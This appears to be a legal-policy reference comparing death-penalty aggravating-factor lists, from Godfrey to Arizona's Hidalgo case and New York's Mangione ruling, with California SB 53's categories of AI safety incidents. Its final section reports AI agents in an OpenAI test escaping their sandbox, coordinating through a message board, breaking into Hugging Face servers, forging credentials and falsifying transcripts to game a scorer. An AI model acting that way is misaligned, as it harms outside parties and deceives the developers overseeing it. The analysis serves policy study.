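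The factor remained in force after *Godfrey*. In *Davis v. Georgia* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case about three more prisoners sentenced under it, a justice complained in a separate opinion that the factor's language "openly invites the jury to impose the death penalty in every murder case".

### From torture to uncertainty

Oklahoma had a similar factor, for murders that were "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel". In one case, Cartwright, a disgruntled former employee of Hugh and Charma Riddle, wounded Charma in the legs with a shotgun in the couple's home. He shot Hugh dead, then cut Charma's throat and stabbed her with a hunting knife the couple had given him for Christmas. She survived. Oklahoma's judges considered the killer's attitude, the method and the victim's suffering when they reviewed such cases, but they did not require any of them.

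In *Maynard v. Cartwright* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Oklahoma's argument that some killings are so obviously heinous that vagueness at the edges does not matter. Justice White, who had dissented in *Godfrey*, wrote for the Court that this argument might work for an ordinary criminal law, where the concern is whether people had fair warning that their conduct was illegal. An aggravating factor must also specify what jurors have to find, and shocking facts cannot make up for its failure to do so. The word "especially" did not fix the vagueness, because an ordinary person could honestly think every intentional, unjustified killing is especially heinous.

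By then Oklahoma's judges had restricted the factor to torture or serious physical abuse. This probably narrows it. Hugh Riddle's murder might well fall outside, because Cartwright slashed and stabbed a different victim, who survived. But White declined to say that this was the only acceptable construction, and other states adopted looser ones.

Arizona's version covered killings that were "especially heinous, cruel or depraved". In 1986 Jeffrey Walton and two companions robbed Thomas Powell, an off-duty marine, and drove him into the desert, where Walton shot him in the head. Powell regained consciousness, blind, and died of thirst, hunger and pneumonia about six days later. Arizona's judges found the killing especially cruel because of Powell's fear before the shot. Their definition of cruelty included mental anguish, such as a victim's uncertainty about his fate. They did not count the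 six days after the shot, because Walton could not have foreseen them. They found depravity in Walton's later remark about Powell wetting himself, which they took as a sign of pleasure in the killing.

In *Walton v. Arizona* the U.S. Supreme Court approved both definitions by five votes to four. White, again writing for the majority, called the definition of cruelty "virtually identical" to the one in *Maynard*. That is hard to accept, because most victims who see a gun have a moment of uncertainty, while few suffer torture or serious physical abuse. The murder of Godfrey's mother-in-law would probably have met Arizona's definition, although Stewart had found nothing that set it apart from other murders.

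Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, went through the Arizona cases to see what the factor excluded. The state's judges had begun with five signs of a heinous or depraved killing, including needless mutilation, senselessness and the victim's helplessness. They kept adding others: the victim was old or very young, the victim had been kind to the killer, the killer used special bullets, or the killer wanted to eliminate a witness. Using too much force counted as gratuitous violence, and using too little counted as cruelty because the victim died slowly. Motive did not exclude a murder either, since killing for no reason was senseless, killing out of hatred could show that the murderer relished it, and killing for money had a factor of its own. Each addition may have been sensible in its own case, but together they excluded few first-degree murders.

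The majority did not examine this record. It reasoned that an Arizona judge, not a jury, chose the sentence, and that judges presumably know and follow their own supreme court's definitions. This argument is much weaker now because a 2002 ruling gave juries the decision on whether an aggravating factor exists, as Sharon (2011) explains in *The “Most Deserving” of Death*. Sharon also finds that courts often treat narrowing as a formality, which a state satisfies by having any aggravating factor at all.

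A definition can also fail by replacing one adjective with another. In *Shell v. Mississippi* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trial judge had given the jury an inadequate definition of "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel."

Idaho's factor applied to a murderer who "exhibited utter disregard for human life". The state's judges took this to mean a "coldblooded, pitiless slayer", and according to Justia's *Implementation of Procedural Requirements*, the Court held in *Arave v. Creech* (1993) that consistent use of this reading cured the vagueness. The majority reasoned that murderers who kill in anger, jealousy or revenge are not cold-blooded. In theory, that excludes many people, but the test depends on what a killer felt, and observers can disagree completely about that. Stewart thought Godfrey was in extreme emotional distress, while White, looking at the same evidence, described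 a "coldblooded executioner's style".

The Court also came to trust state courts more. In *Godfrey*, White argued unsuccessfully that judges who could develop a limiting construction could surely remember it in the next case. In *Bell v. Cone* (2005), as Justia summarises it, the Court presumed that a state supreme court had applied its narrow reading because it had done so many times before. Of all these constructions, only the requirement of torture or serious physical abuse clearly narrows the phrase.

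### The residual clause in Johnson

The Armed Career Criminal Act, a federal sentencing law, had a similar history. It set a minimum of 15 years in prison for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Part of its definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any other crime that presented a serious potential risk of physical injury. Lawyers called this last part the residual clause.

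Between 2007 and 2011 the justices interpreted the clause in four cases. They decided it covered attempted burglary and fleeing from the police in a car, but not drunk driving or failing to report to prison, and they struggled to agree on one test. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned an earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, they stopped looking for one and held that the clause was too vague to enforce.

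Justice Scalia's opinion identified two sources of uncertainty. Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary way of committing the crime and estimate its risk. They then had to decide how much risk was enough. The named crimes gave them little help, because burglary and extortion often injure nobody and it is unclear what level of danger they share with arson. The specific items in a list can clarify a general one only if they have something definite in common.

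*Johnson* was about fair warning, and White had thought in *Maynard* that this kind of vagueness called for a less demanding test. The Court nevertheless struck down the clause, even though some crimes obviously came within it. But Scalia accepted that laws could generally apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A judge who knows what happened can assess how risky it was, even if imprecisely.

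### When a broad item works

A workable catch-all depends on something that a decision-maker could look for and fail to find. Evidence can show that nobody beat or tortured a victim before death, but it is hard to imagine evidence that a murder was not horrible. The people applying the clause also need its definition before they decide because, as Marshall pointed out, appeal judges can say whether a sensible jury might have chosen death under the correct definition, but not what the actual jurors would have done. Counting how often anyone finds that a case falls outside the clause also helps. Georgia's judges could have learned from their own records that they had gone four years without rejecting a single finding that the clause applied.

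Burger's best argument for broad wording was the *Harris* case. Harris killed a young woman for the thrill of it and later said he had wanted nothing from her except her life. Many people would put that among the worst murders. Yet Stewart conceded in a footnote that it apparently involved no physical torture, so it might not meet the narrow reading of the catch-all that Georgia's judges had promised in that same case. Once a court limits a catch-all to physical abuse, it becomes another specific item, and the list again fails to cover a thrill killing without such abuse.

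White added that jurors who had heard all the evidence, and state judges who saw one macabre case after another, were better placed than the U.S. Supreme Court to say what was vile. He had a point, since murders can be terrible in many different ways, and Kaplow's analysis suggests that standards suit rare and varied cases better than rules do. But White's defence depends on state judges being willing to rule that some murders did not qualify, and the Georgia and Arizona records show little sign of that willingness.

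Drafters can keep some of the flexibility by specifying the kind of harm but not how it is caused. "Serious physical abuse before death" covers any method of abuse, including one that no legislator has imagined. A catch-all for AI incidents could similarly cover serious injury however it was caused, although that extension is this reference's own. Such a clause would still miss kinds of harm its drafters had not named.

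## How capital lists grew, and what they still missed

A list of aggravating factors can cover nearly every murder even when each factor is fairly precise. Judges who test one factor at a time, as they did with the catch-all factors in Georgia and Oklahoma, may approve every factor without asking how many murders the whole list leaves out. Lawyers for Abel Hidalgo, an Arizona prisoner, tried to get judges to consider the list as a whole.

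Hidalgo killed someone for $1,000 from a gang member and also killed a bystander. He pleaded guilty, and a jury in Maricopa County sentenced him to death. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, in which his lawyers Corey, Ohanesian and colleagues asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, lists the four aggravating factors the jurors found: he had committed another offence punishable by life in prison or death, had earlier convictions for serious offences, had killed more than one person, and had killed one of the two for money. The Arizona Supreme Court later overturned the finding about earlier convictions but upheld the sentence.

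### Ten cases outside the list

Arizona defines first-degree murder very broadly and left it to the aggravating factors alone to narrow which cases are eligible for the death penalty. Breyer (2018) explains in *Hidalgo v. Arizona* that the crime includes every premeditated killing, along with deaths in the course of 22 other felonies, one of which is transporting marijuana for sale. Some states instead narrow the definition of the crime itself. Louisiana's capital murder law, for example, required an intent to kill or seriously injure and a further element, such as payment or a child victim.

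Before his trial, Hidalgo asked for a hearing where experts could show that the factors excluded almost nobody. Seventeen other defendants filed similar motions. The evidence, much of it from public-records requests, covered first-degree murder cases in Maricopa County between 2002 and 2012. At least one factor was present in 856 of 866 cases, or nearly 99%, though Breyer puts the share at about 98%.

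Arizona's first list after *Furman* had seven factors. By the time of Hidalgo's crime it had ten, and the legislature later added four more:

- the killer meant to help or join a criminal gang or syndicate;
- the killer wanted to silence or punish a witness;
- the killing was "cold, calculated" and had no pretence of moral or legal justification;
- the killer used a remote stun gun.

These additions accounted for little of the list's breadth. Cassia Spohn, who wrote the study of the Maricopa records, went back and applied only the older ten factors. According to Corey, Ohanesian and colleagues, in *Reply Brief in Support of Certiorari*, 97.8% of the defendants were still eligible for death. If Spohn used the same 866 cases, the four new factors made about nine more defendants eligible.

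These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and nobody cross-examined the people who produced them. Evidence of a factor in a case file is also weaker than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and even Hidalgo's jury made one finding that was overturned on appeal. Prosecutors may charge first-degree murder more readily when an aggravating factor is present, which would put too many eligible cases in the sample. For these reasons, I expect the true percentage to be somewhat lower. But the researchers would have to be wrong about more than 400 cases for the list to exclude even half of the sample.

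### Arizona's other safeguards

The Arizona Supreme Court did not dispute the figures and assumed that nearly every first-degree murder could support at least one factor. It decided that this was acceptable because the state also restricted death sentences through the definition of first-degree murder, the factors themselves, the requirement to prove them beyond a reasonable doubt, mandatory appeals, and the jury's duty to consider mitigating circumstances. It also noted that prosecutors did not seek death in most first-degree cases.

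Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by three other justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, thought these safeguards did not do the required narrowing. The definition of murder was too broad to help, and the Arizona judges had assumed that the factors excluded almost nobody. Strict proof and appeals may prevent false findings, but they do not shorten the list. Mitigating circumstances belong to the selection stage, and narrowing has to happen before that. The state also could not leave narrowing to prosecutors, because under *Zant* and later cases the legislature must do it in the statute.

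Arizona's better argument was that each factor, taken alone, singled out some murders. Its judges wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court had never looked beyond the particular case to ask how many murders a state's whole list covered. Hidalgo's lawyers replied that the Court had examined the laws of Louisiana and Texas as wholes. I find their reply convincing, mainly because a defendant needs to meet only one factor to be eligible, so the number of people eligible depends on all the factors together. Courts in Nevada, Illinois and Delaware had accepted that a list might in principle be too broad, although none had struck one down.

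Breyer still agreed that the Court should not take the case, because no court had held a hearing on the evidence. Nobody had described the 866 cases, so a few factors might have accounted for most of the eligibility. The lower courts also had not explored how far a statistical study could settle the constitutional question.

Arizona's lawyers were partly responsible for the thin record. They had told the state's judges that a hearing was unnecessary because Hidalgo would lose even if all his facts were true. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, they argued instead that his study examined the wrong list, because the list had only ten factors when he committed his crime. Breyer invited other defendants to bring a fuller record, but his statement had no legal force, and the Arizona ruling stood.

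### Why narrow factors make a broad list

Suppose each factor fits 20% of murders, independently of the others. The chance that a murder fails to meet any given factor is 0.8, and the chance that it meets none of *n* factors is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. The list therefore covers 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> of murders.

| Number of factors | Murders covered | Added by the last factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20 percentage points |
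| 5 | 67% | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 points |
| 14 | 96% | 1.1 points |

Each of the fourteen factors in this example leaves out four murders in five, so a judge who reviewed them one at a time would find each one narrow. But a defendant would face the whole list, which leaves out only one murder in 23.

Real factors are not independent. Troy Gregg met two of Georgia's factors, killing during a robbery and killing for money, through essentially one fact about the crime. Such overlap reduces the share of murders that a list covers. If the same 20% of murders met all fourteen factors, the whole list would still cover only 20%. If each factor instead covered a different 20%, five would cover every murder. Nobody can tell where a statute falls between these extremes just by reading it, which is why Hidalgo's lawyers needed case files.

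Factors also differ greatly in how many cases they cover. Most lists include killings during another felony, and Sharon cites a study by David McCord in which more than 60% of defendants had killed during arson, burglary, kidnapping, rape or robbery. In the simple model, replacing one of the ten factors that each cover 20% of cases with one that covers 60% raises total coverage from 89% to 95%.

Some factors come close to repeating the definition of the crime. A murderer who lies in wait has nearly always premeditated the killing, and so has one who kills in a "cold, calculated" manner. If the law already requires premeditation for most first-degree murders, such a factor may exclude very few of them. Margaret McKeown, a federal appeals judge, wrote that California's "lying in wait" factor "gives us a bucket", whereas the Constitution requires a funnel to narrow the pool of defendants.

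### Counts from other states

Researchers have found broad eligibility in several other places, though they did not all count the same thing.

| Place | Group studied | Met at least one factor | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | First-degree murder cases, 2002–2012 | 856 of 866 | Breyer |
| California | Adults convicted of first-degree murder | More than 90% | Sharon |
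| Colorado | Convicted murderers | About 90% | Wang |
| Georgia | People convicted of murder over five years | 86% | Sharon |
| Charleston County, South Carolina | Convicted murderers | About 80% | Wang |
| Missouri | People convicted of homicide | 76% | Sharon |

The Colorado figure comes from a 2013 study by Justin Marceau and colleagues, and the Georgia figure from the Baldus group. These percentages are a poor way to rank the states, because the studies may have counted different groups. If Missouri's researchers counted people convicted of less serious homicides, for instance, a list that covers 76% of that group could be broader than one that covers 90% of first-degree murderers. The studies consistently found that lists meant to single out the worst murders cover most of the murders studied.

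Steven Shatz and Nina Rivkind, who studied California's law in 1997, proposed a numerical test for whether a state's death-eligible group is small enough. They read *Furman* as requiring that at least 20% of the people eligible for death be sentenced to it. Studies cited in that case had found that juries in death-penalty states were sentencing only 15% to 20% of convicted murderers to death, a rate the majority thought too low. Under their test, a state that sentences five of every hundred murderers to death may make no more than 25 of every hundred eligible.

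Georgia would fail badly. In the records that Thaxton studied, 54 of 1,238 eligible murderers received a death sentence, or about 4%.

The test is useful because it connects the eligibility stage to what happens after it. But a state can pass by executing more people as well as by shortening its list. The result can also change while the list stays the same. Sharon reports that American courts imposed about 300 death sentences a year in the mid-1990s but only 106 in 2009, so a list that was just narrow enough in the first period could have failed in the second. A short list of badly chosen factors might also pass. Some scholars therefore want two tests, one for how many murderers a list covers and another for whether those murderers deserve harsher treatment than the ones it leaves out.

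### How a list grows

Legislators who had started from the Model Penal Code's eight factors later added new ones "like Christmas tree ornaments", as Jonathan Simon and Christina Spaulding put it in a passage Sharon quotes. In the 1980s and 1990s the new factors often concerned drugs, gangs and drive-by shootings. The law professor Jeffrey Kirchmeier found in 2006 that more than twenty states had added factors since 1995. By then, most death-penalty states had at least ten, and more than fifty different factors existed across the country.

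Many additions followed particular murders. Colorado's legislators added the killing of a pregnant woman just after a widely reported case. An Illinois state senator who wanted a factor for gang murders cited the killing of a fifteen-year-old boy by gang members in a colleague's district. Connecticut added environmental conservation officers after one legislator argued that the list already protected volunteer firefighters and that adding the officers was a matter of "respect". As Sharon points out, the Connecticut debate was mostly about which victims deserved recognition. The legislators largely ignored whether someone who kills a conservation officer is worse than other murderers, which is the question a list of aggravating factors is supposed to answer.

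Simon and Spaulding call such factors "tokens of our esteem", which explains why a list grows more easily than it shrinks. A legislator who opposes a new factor seems to be saying that the latest victim mattered less than the people already on the list, and one who proposes removing a factor seems to be saying that about an entire profession. Reform commissions in Illinois and Massachusetts recommended lists of only five or six factors. Illinois legislators left the shorter list out of the package of death-penalty reforms they passed, although the state's commission had backed it unanimously.

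A factor added after a notorious murder may not fill a gap in the list, as Florida's Jessica Lunsford Act shows. Lunsford was nine when a convicted sex offender killed her in 2005. Florida's legislators responded with harsher laws for sex offenders, including an aggravating factor for murders they commit. The killing came before the new factor, but a Florida court was still able to sentence the killer to death under the existing list.

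The Briggs Initiative, a California ballot measure, more than doubled the state's list in the late 1970s. Its supporters told voters that if someone high on drugs killed them that night for a thrill, the killer would escape the death penalty because the existing law "does not apply to every murderer". They promised that their measure would. They were worried about under-inclusion, and proposed to solve it by giving up narrowing altogether. A court that strikes down one vague factor does little to narrow a list meant to cover every murderer.

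### A killing outside New York's list

Long lists can still miss cases. New York has no death penalty today, but it keeps a list of circumstances that raise an intentional killing from second-degree to first-degree murder, the highest grade, and careful planning alone is not enough to qualify.

One of the listed circumstances is killing "in furtherance of an act of terrorism". The state enacted its terrorism law on 17 September 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, and borrowed much of the wording from federal law. For this circumstance to apply, the killer must intend to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect a government's conduct by murder, assassination or kidnapping. The law also cites seven examples, including the September 11 attacks and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

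On 4 December 2024 a masked man shot Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. He left shell casings marked with words such as "delay" and "depose". Five days later, police in Pennsylvania arrested Luigi Mangione, who had a gun and a notebook in his backpack. Manhattan prosecutors charged him with first-degree murder on the theory that the killing was terrorism. They argued that he had no personal vendetta against Thompson and had used violence to broadcast a political message, which inspired threats against the company's employees.

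The trial judge dismissed both terrorism counts in September 2025. Carro (2025), in *People v Mangione*, found no evidence that Mangione had tried to influence a government, since he had made no demands and sought no particular policy. Prosecutors relied heavily on the phrase "revolutionary anarchism" in his notebook, but Carro thought two words were not enough to show that intent. He decided that a "civilian population" meant the people who live in an area, or some group of them, and that a company's employees did not qualify. Even if they did, Mangione seemed to want to "win public support" by drawing attention to greed in health insurance, rather than to frighten the staff. Some employees were afraid after the shooting, but Carro observed that any murder can cause fear, just as a random killing on the subway will make passengers nervous about taking it.

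Carro also relied on *People v. Morales*, in which a gang member shot at a rival outside a christening party and killed a ten-year-old girl. New York's highest court ruled in 2012 that the shooting was not terrorism, and that judges should use the seven examples in the law as guideposts. Carro found that those examples involved indiscriminate killing, while Thompson's killer had chosen one man. New York's legislators chose their examples better than the drafters of the residual clause in *Johnson*, whose examples had little in common.

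The drawback of the examples is that they can narrow the law beyond its text. The statutory definition does not require indiscriminate killing. Carro inferred that feature from the attacks legislators had in mind in September 2001, and that inference helped to exclude a kind of political murder they had probably not considered. He left open whether the law could ever apply to an attack with a single victim.

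I lean towards thinking that New York's list failed here, but that Carro was right to leave Thompson's murder out of the terrorism item. If the list is meant to cover the gravest murders, it should have covered this one. Carro himself described the evidence as showing a "premeditated and calculated execution", and prosecutors had found no other listed circumstance to charge. But if the terrorism item is meant to punish attacks that terrorise the public, this murder didn't belong under it, and a judge who stretched the words to include it would have made them fit many other killings. Legislators could have covered assassinations intended to send a political message in a separate item with its own definition, without calling them terrorism.

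The omission removed the prospect of a mandatory sentence of life without parole, but Mangione still faced a second-degree murder charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mangione First-Degree Murder Charge in NY Case Is Dismissed* (2025). In August 2026, before the state trial began, he pleaded guilty to two stalking charges in a separate federal case and admitted that he had followed Thompson to New York and shot him (Max, 2026, *Luigi Mangione's September trial is off*). His lawyers asked Carro to dismiss the remaining state charges as a second prosecution for the same crime. Carro postponed the state trial and set the next date for 10 December.

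Prosecutors opposed the request in October, arguing that the murder charge "has nothing to do" with the stalking charges (Scannell, del Valle and Brown, *State prosecutors argue Luigi Mangione’s ‘different crimes’ mean double jeopardy doesn’t apply*, 2026). Searches in early December 2026 found no ruling on the motion. AP's *A timeline of Luigi Mangione’s criminal cases* (2026) gives 18 December as the date of the federal sentencing.

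### Virginia's snipers and the bar on retroactive factors

Virginia's legislators also reacted to September 11 by making murder in an act of terrorism a capital crime, and the law took effect in 2002. That October, John Allen Muhammad and a teenage accomplice shot strangers with a rifle around Washington, D.C., killing ten people in three weeks.

Virginia's item depended on the killer's purpose rather than the method, so it could apply to these attacks even though they looked nothing like a hijacking. A jury convicted Muhammad under it, and the state's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2005. The court read the law as requiring "pervasive intimidation of the community", a phrase Carro later quoted when deciding whether a company's employees could count as a population. Muhammad clearly met this requirement, since anyone in the region might have been his next victim. The new item therefore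 covered a method that its drafters may never have considered. But the jury also convicted him under an older provision, for killing more than one person within three years, so the new item was not essential.

The timing of additions also mattered because the U.S. Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. If Virginia had added terrorism to its list in November 2002, prosecutors could not have used it to make Muhammad eligible for death. For the same reason, Florida's factor for sex offenders came too late for the murder that inspired it. Arizona's claim that Hidalgo's lawyers had studied the wrong list also depended on which factors were in force when he killed.

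A legislature that lists a new kind of murder only after one has occurred will therefore always miss the first. This gives drafters a legitimate reason to list kinds of murder they have not yet seen, though it also encourages lists as broad as Arizona's.

The comparison with AI is this report's own, and the two situations differ on retroactivity. A new duty to report AI incidents need not punish anyone for the past, so a regulator could ask companies to search their past records for events that meet a new criterion. But penalising a company for not reporting those events at the time would raise the same objection as a retroactive aggravating factor.

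### Which failure has more evidence behind it

Over-inclusion is much better documented than under-inclusion. Researchers have counted eligible murderers in at least six states, and in each the list covered a large majority. The evidence for under-inclusion is mostly individual cases, such as Thompson's murder or the thrill killing in *Harris*, and people can dispute whether the list should have covered them.

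Part of this difference comes from how easy each error is to study. To measure over-inclusion, a researcher can check a set of murder convictions against the statute. Measuring under-inclusion requires judging which of the remaining murders were among the worst, and the relevant files may be hard to find. In New York, for example, prosecutors normally charge a murder that fits nothing on the list as second-degree murder, so it looks like any other case of that kind. The growth of the lists is not good evidence of gaps either, because legislators added factors for murders that were already eligible.

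Still, Arizona's list can have wrongly excluded at most ten of the 866 cases in the Maricopa records, because it covered all the others. Covering so many cases meant that it did almost nothing to identify the worst murders. New York's list did exclude a notorious killing, which is a risk with any list that really narrows eligibility for the death penalty.

Wang proposes that legislators instead list mitigating factors that rule out a death sentence, so that murderers who met none of them would remain eligible. Wang argues that courts would find such a law easier to enforce. It would also make an unforeseen kind of murder eligible until someone excluded it, whereas under a list of aggravating factors it is ineligible until someone adds it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. For executions, many people would rather leave a terrible murderer ineligible than make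 an ordinary one eligible.

A researcher could start to find out what Arizona's list missed by reading the files on the ten Maricopa cases that met none of its aggravating factors, which nobody described to the Supreme Court.

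## California's list of critical safety incidents and the Hugging Face attack

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law lists four kinds of incident, compared with the fourteen aggravating factors in Arizona's death-penalty law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. A state official later said that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting.

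### What developers must report

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
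2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer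 or user.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reports must state whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company, so the legislators were also thinking of models not yet on sale.

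In the statute's findings, legislators wrote that timely reporting helps the government respond when models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. They named hacking and loss of control among the dangers. A reader can use this stated purpose to check whether the list leaves out incidents it should include.

All four items are incident criteria. SB 53 deals with capability criteria separately, by requiring large developers to write and publish their own thresholds, as OpenAI does with its levels of cyber risk.

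### The attack

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had fewer safeguards than its public products so that the company could measure their full ability. They worked as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, without contact with other agents.

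Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They got around the controls that isolated them and left each other messages on an improvised board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety lab. They concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked in order to fool it. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

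According to OpenAI's longer technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository and submitted a draft change to the company's code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

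Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Their agreement with the company limited them to seven questions about the agents and the test, and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. There is therefore much better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's.

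### The items that require harm

No account of the attack reports a death or an injury, which rules out items one and three. Even if the agents had copied the weights of every model OpenAI owns, item one would not have applied unless someone had been killed or injured as a result.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but item three also requires an injury. That requirement leads to strange results. A developer would have to report a frontier model that went out of control while operating a warehouse robot and broke a worker's finger, but item three does not apply when hundreds of agents spend days attacking another company against their developer's wishes and nobody is injured.

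The attack does not meet item two because the harm was too small. It matches two of the three causes in the definition of catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack without human oversight and the agents evaded their developer's control, but nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. By the time an event satisfies item two, the state will usually have heard about it from hospitals or the news. Officials could still learn from a report that an AI model was involved, but the report would come too late to serve as a warning.

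### Deceiving the developer

Item four does not require anyone to have suffered harm, so it is the only one that could plausibly cover the attack.

The agents certainly practiced deception. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, and they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

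A lawyer for OpenAI could answer that this deception was aimed at a test's scorer, whereas item four concerns a developer's controls and monitoring. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts always had the automated scorer in mind, not a person. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings under the same title, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the most severe examples was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents were trying to fool a check of their transcripts for honest solutions, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

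This answer is weaker than it looks, because a developer also relies on transcripts to learn what its agents have done. An agent that falsifies one to improve its score may also mislead a safety team. OpenAI's technical report also contains better evidence of deception than the transcripts. It describes agents forging administrator credentials that the company's systems accepted, and passing off their own files as trusted ones. These tricks fooled machines rather than people, but a large company controls AI agents mostly through machines, so item four would cover very little if it required a human victim.

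The law's exception for evaluations appears only in item four, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A company might, for example, tempt a model to disable its own monitoring, to see whether it would. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published soon after the attack, described this exception too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to have models attack target programs, not to test whether they would forge credentials on OpenAI's own network or falsify their transcripts.

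"Designed" refers to what the testers intended, and they had included the impossible tasks by mistake. This holds even if a test that removes safeguards, rewards hacking and includes impossible tasks is bound to elicit cheating. Reading "designed" to cover every such test would also make a bad rule, because companies do much of their riskiest work during evaluations, and anything that went wrong there would be exempt.

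The last clause of item four is the hardest to apply. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the law does not specify the baseline, which could be the risk before the deception, the risk from a similar but honest model, or the developer's previous estimate. The law also does not specify how large an increase is material. Suppose a developer put the yearly chance that its model would cause a $1 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, and an incident led it to revise that to 1 in 1,000. The risk would be ten times as high, and the expected loss would rise from $100,000 to $1 million a year, but the chance of a disaster would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether that increase is material.

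There is a good case that the attack met this test. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Its technical report describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. After reading that, an informed person would probably think a far more destructive attack was more likely than they had before.

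However, the incident may not meet item four, which requires the deception itself to show the increased risk. OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, so the test may be weak evidence about the risk from released models. The deception was also only loosely connected to the attack. The falsified transcripts were mostly experiments, and according to the technical report, much of the forgery on OpenAI's own network did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

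The attack probably involved the kind of deception the list covers and probably fell outside the exception for evaluations. Whether it showed enough additional risk is debatable, and a company could decide in good faith that it did not.

In capital cases, vague wording made aggravating factors over-inclusive because the prosecutors who relied on it wanted a death sentence. Under SB 53, a developer decides first whether an incident is reportable, and it may have little to gain from reporting. It can read an unclear phrase narrowly and not report, which makes the item under-inclusive. This comparison is this reference's own, and none of the sources on SB 53 draws it. If it is right, a drafter who borrows a vague phrase from another field should first ask who will apply it and what they want.

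### How the list lost its wider wording

An earlier version of SB 53's four items would probably have covered the attack, so the gap did not come from a failure to foresee such incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, sets out that version.

| Item | Wording in July 2025 | Change in the enacted law | Hugging Face attack |
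| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, copying or alteration | Must result in death or bodily injury | Outside the enacted item |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Number of people lowered to 50 | Outside both |
| Loss of control | Causing death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Damage to property no longer counts | Probably inside the first, outside the second |
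| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably inside the first, arguable under the second |

Legislators narrowed the wording late, in amendments printed the week before a hearing on 11 September. In its second analysis, written for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

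At that point the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

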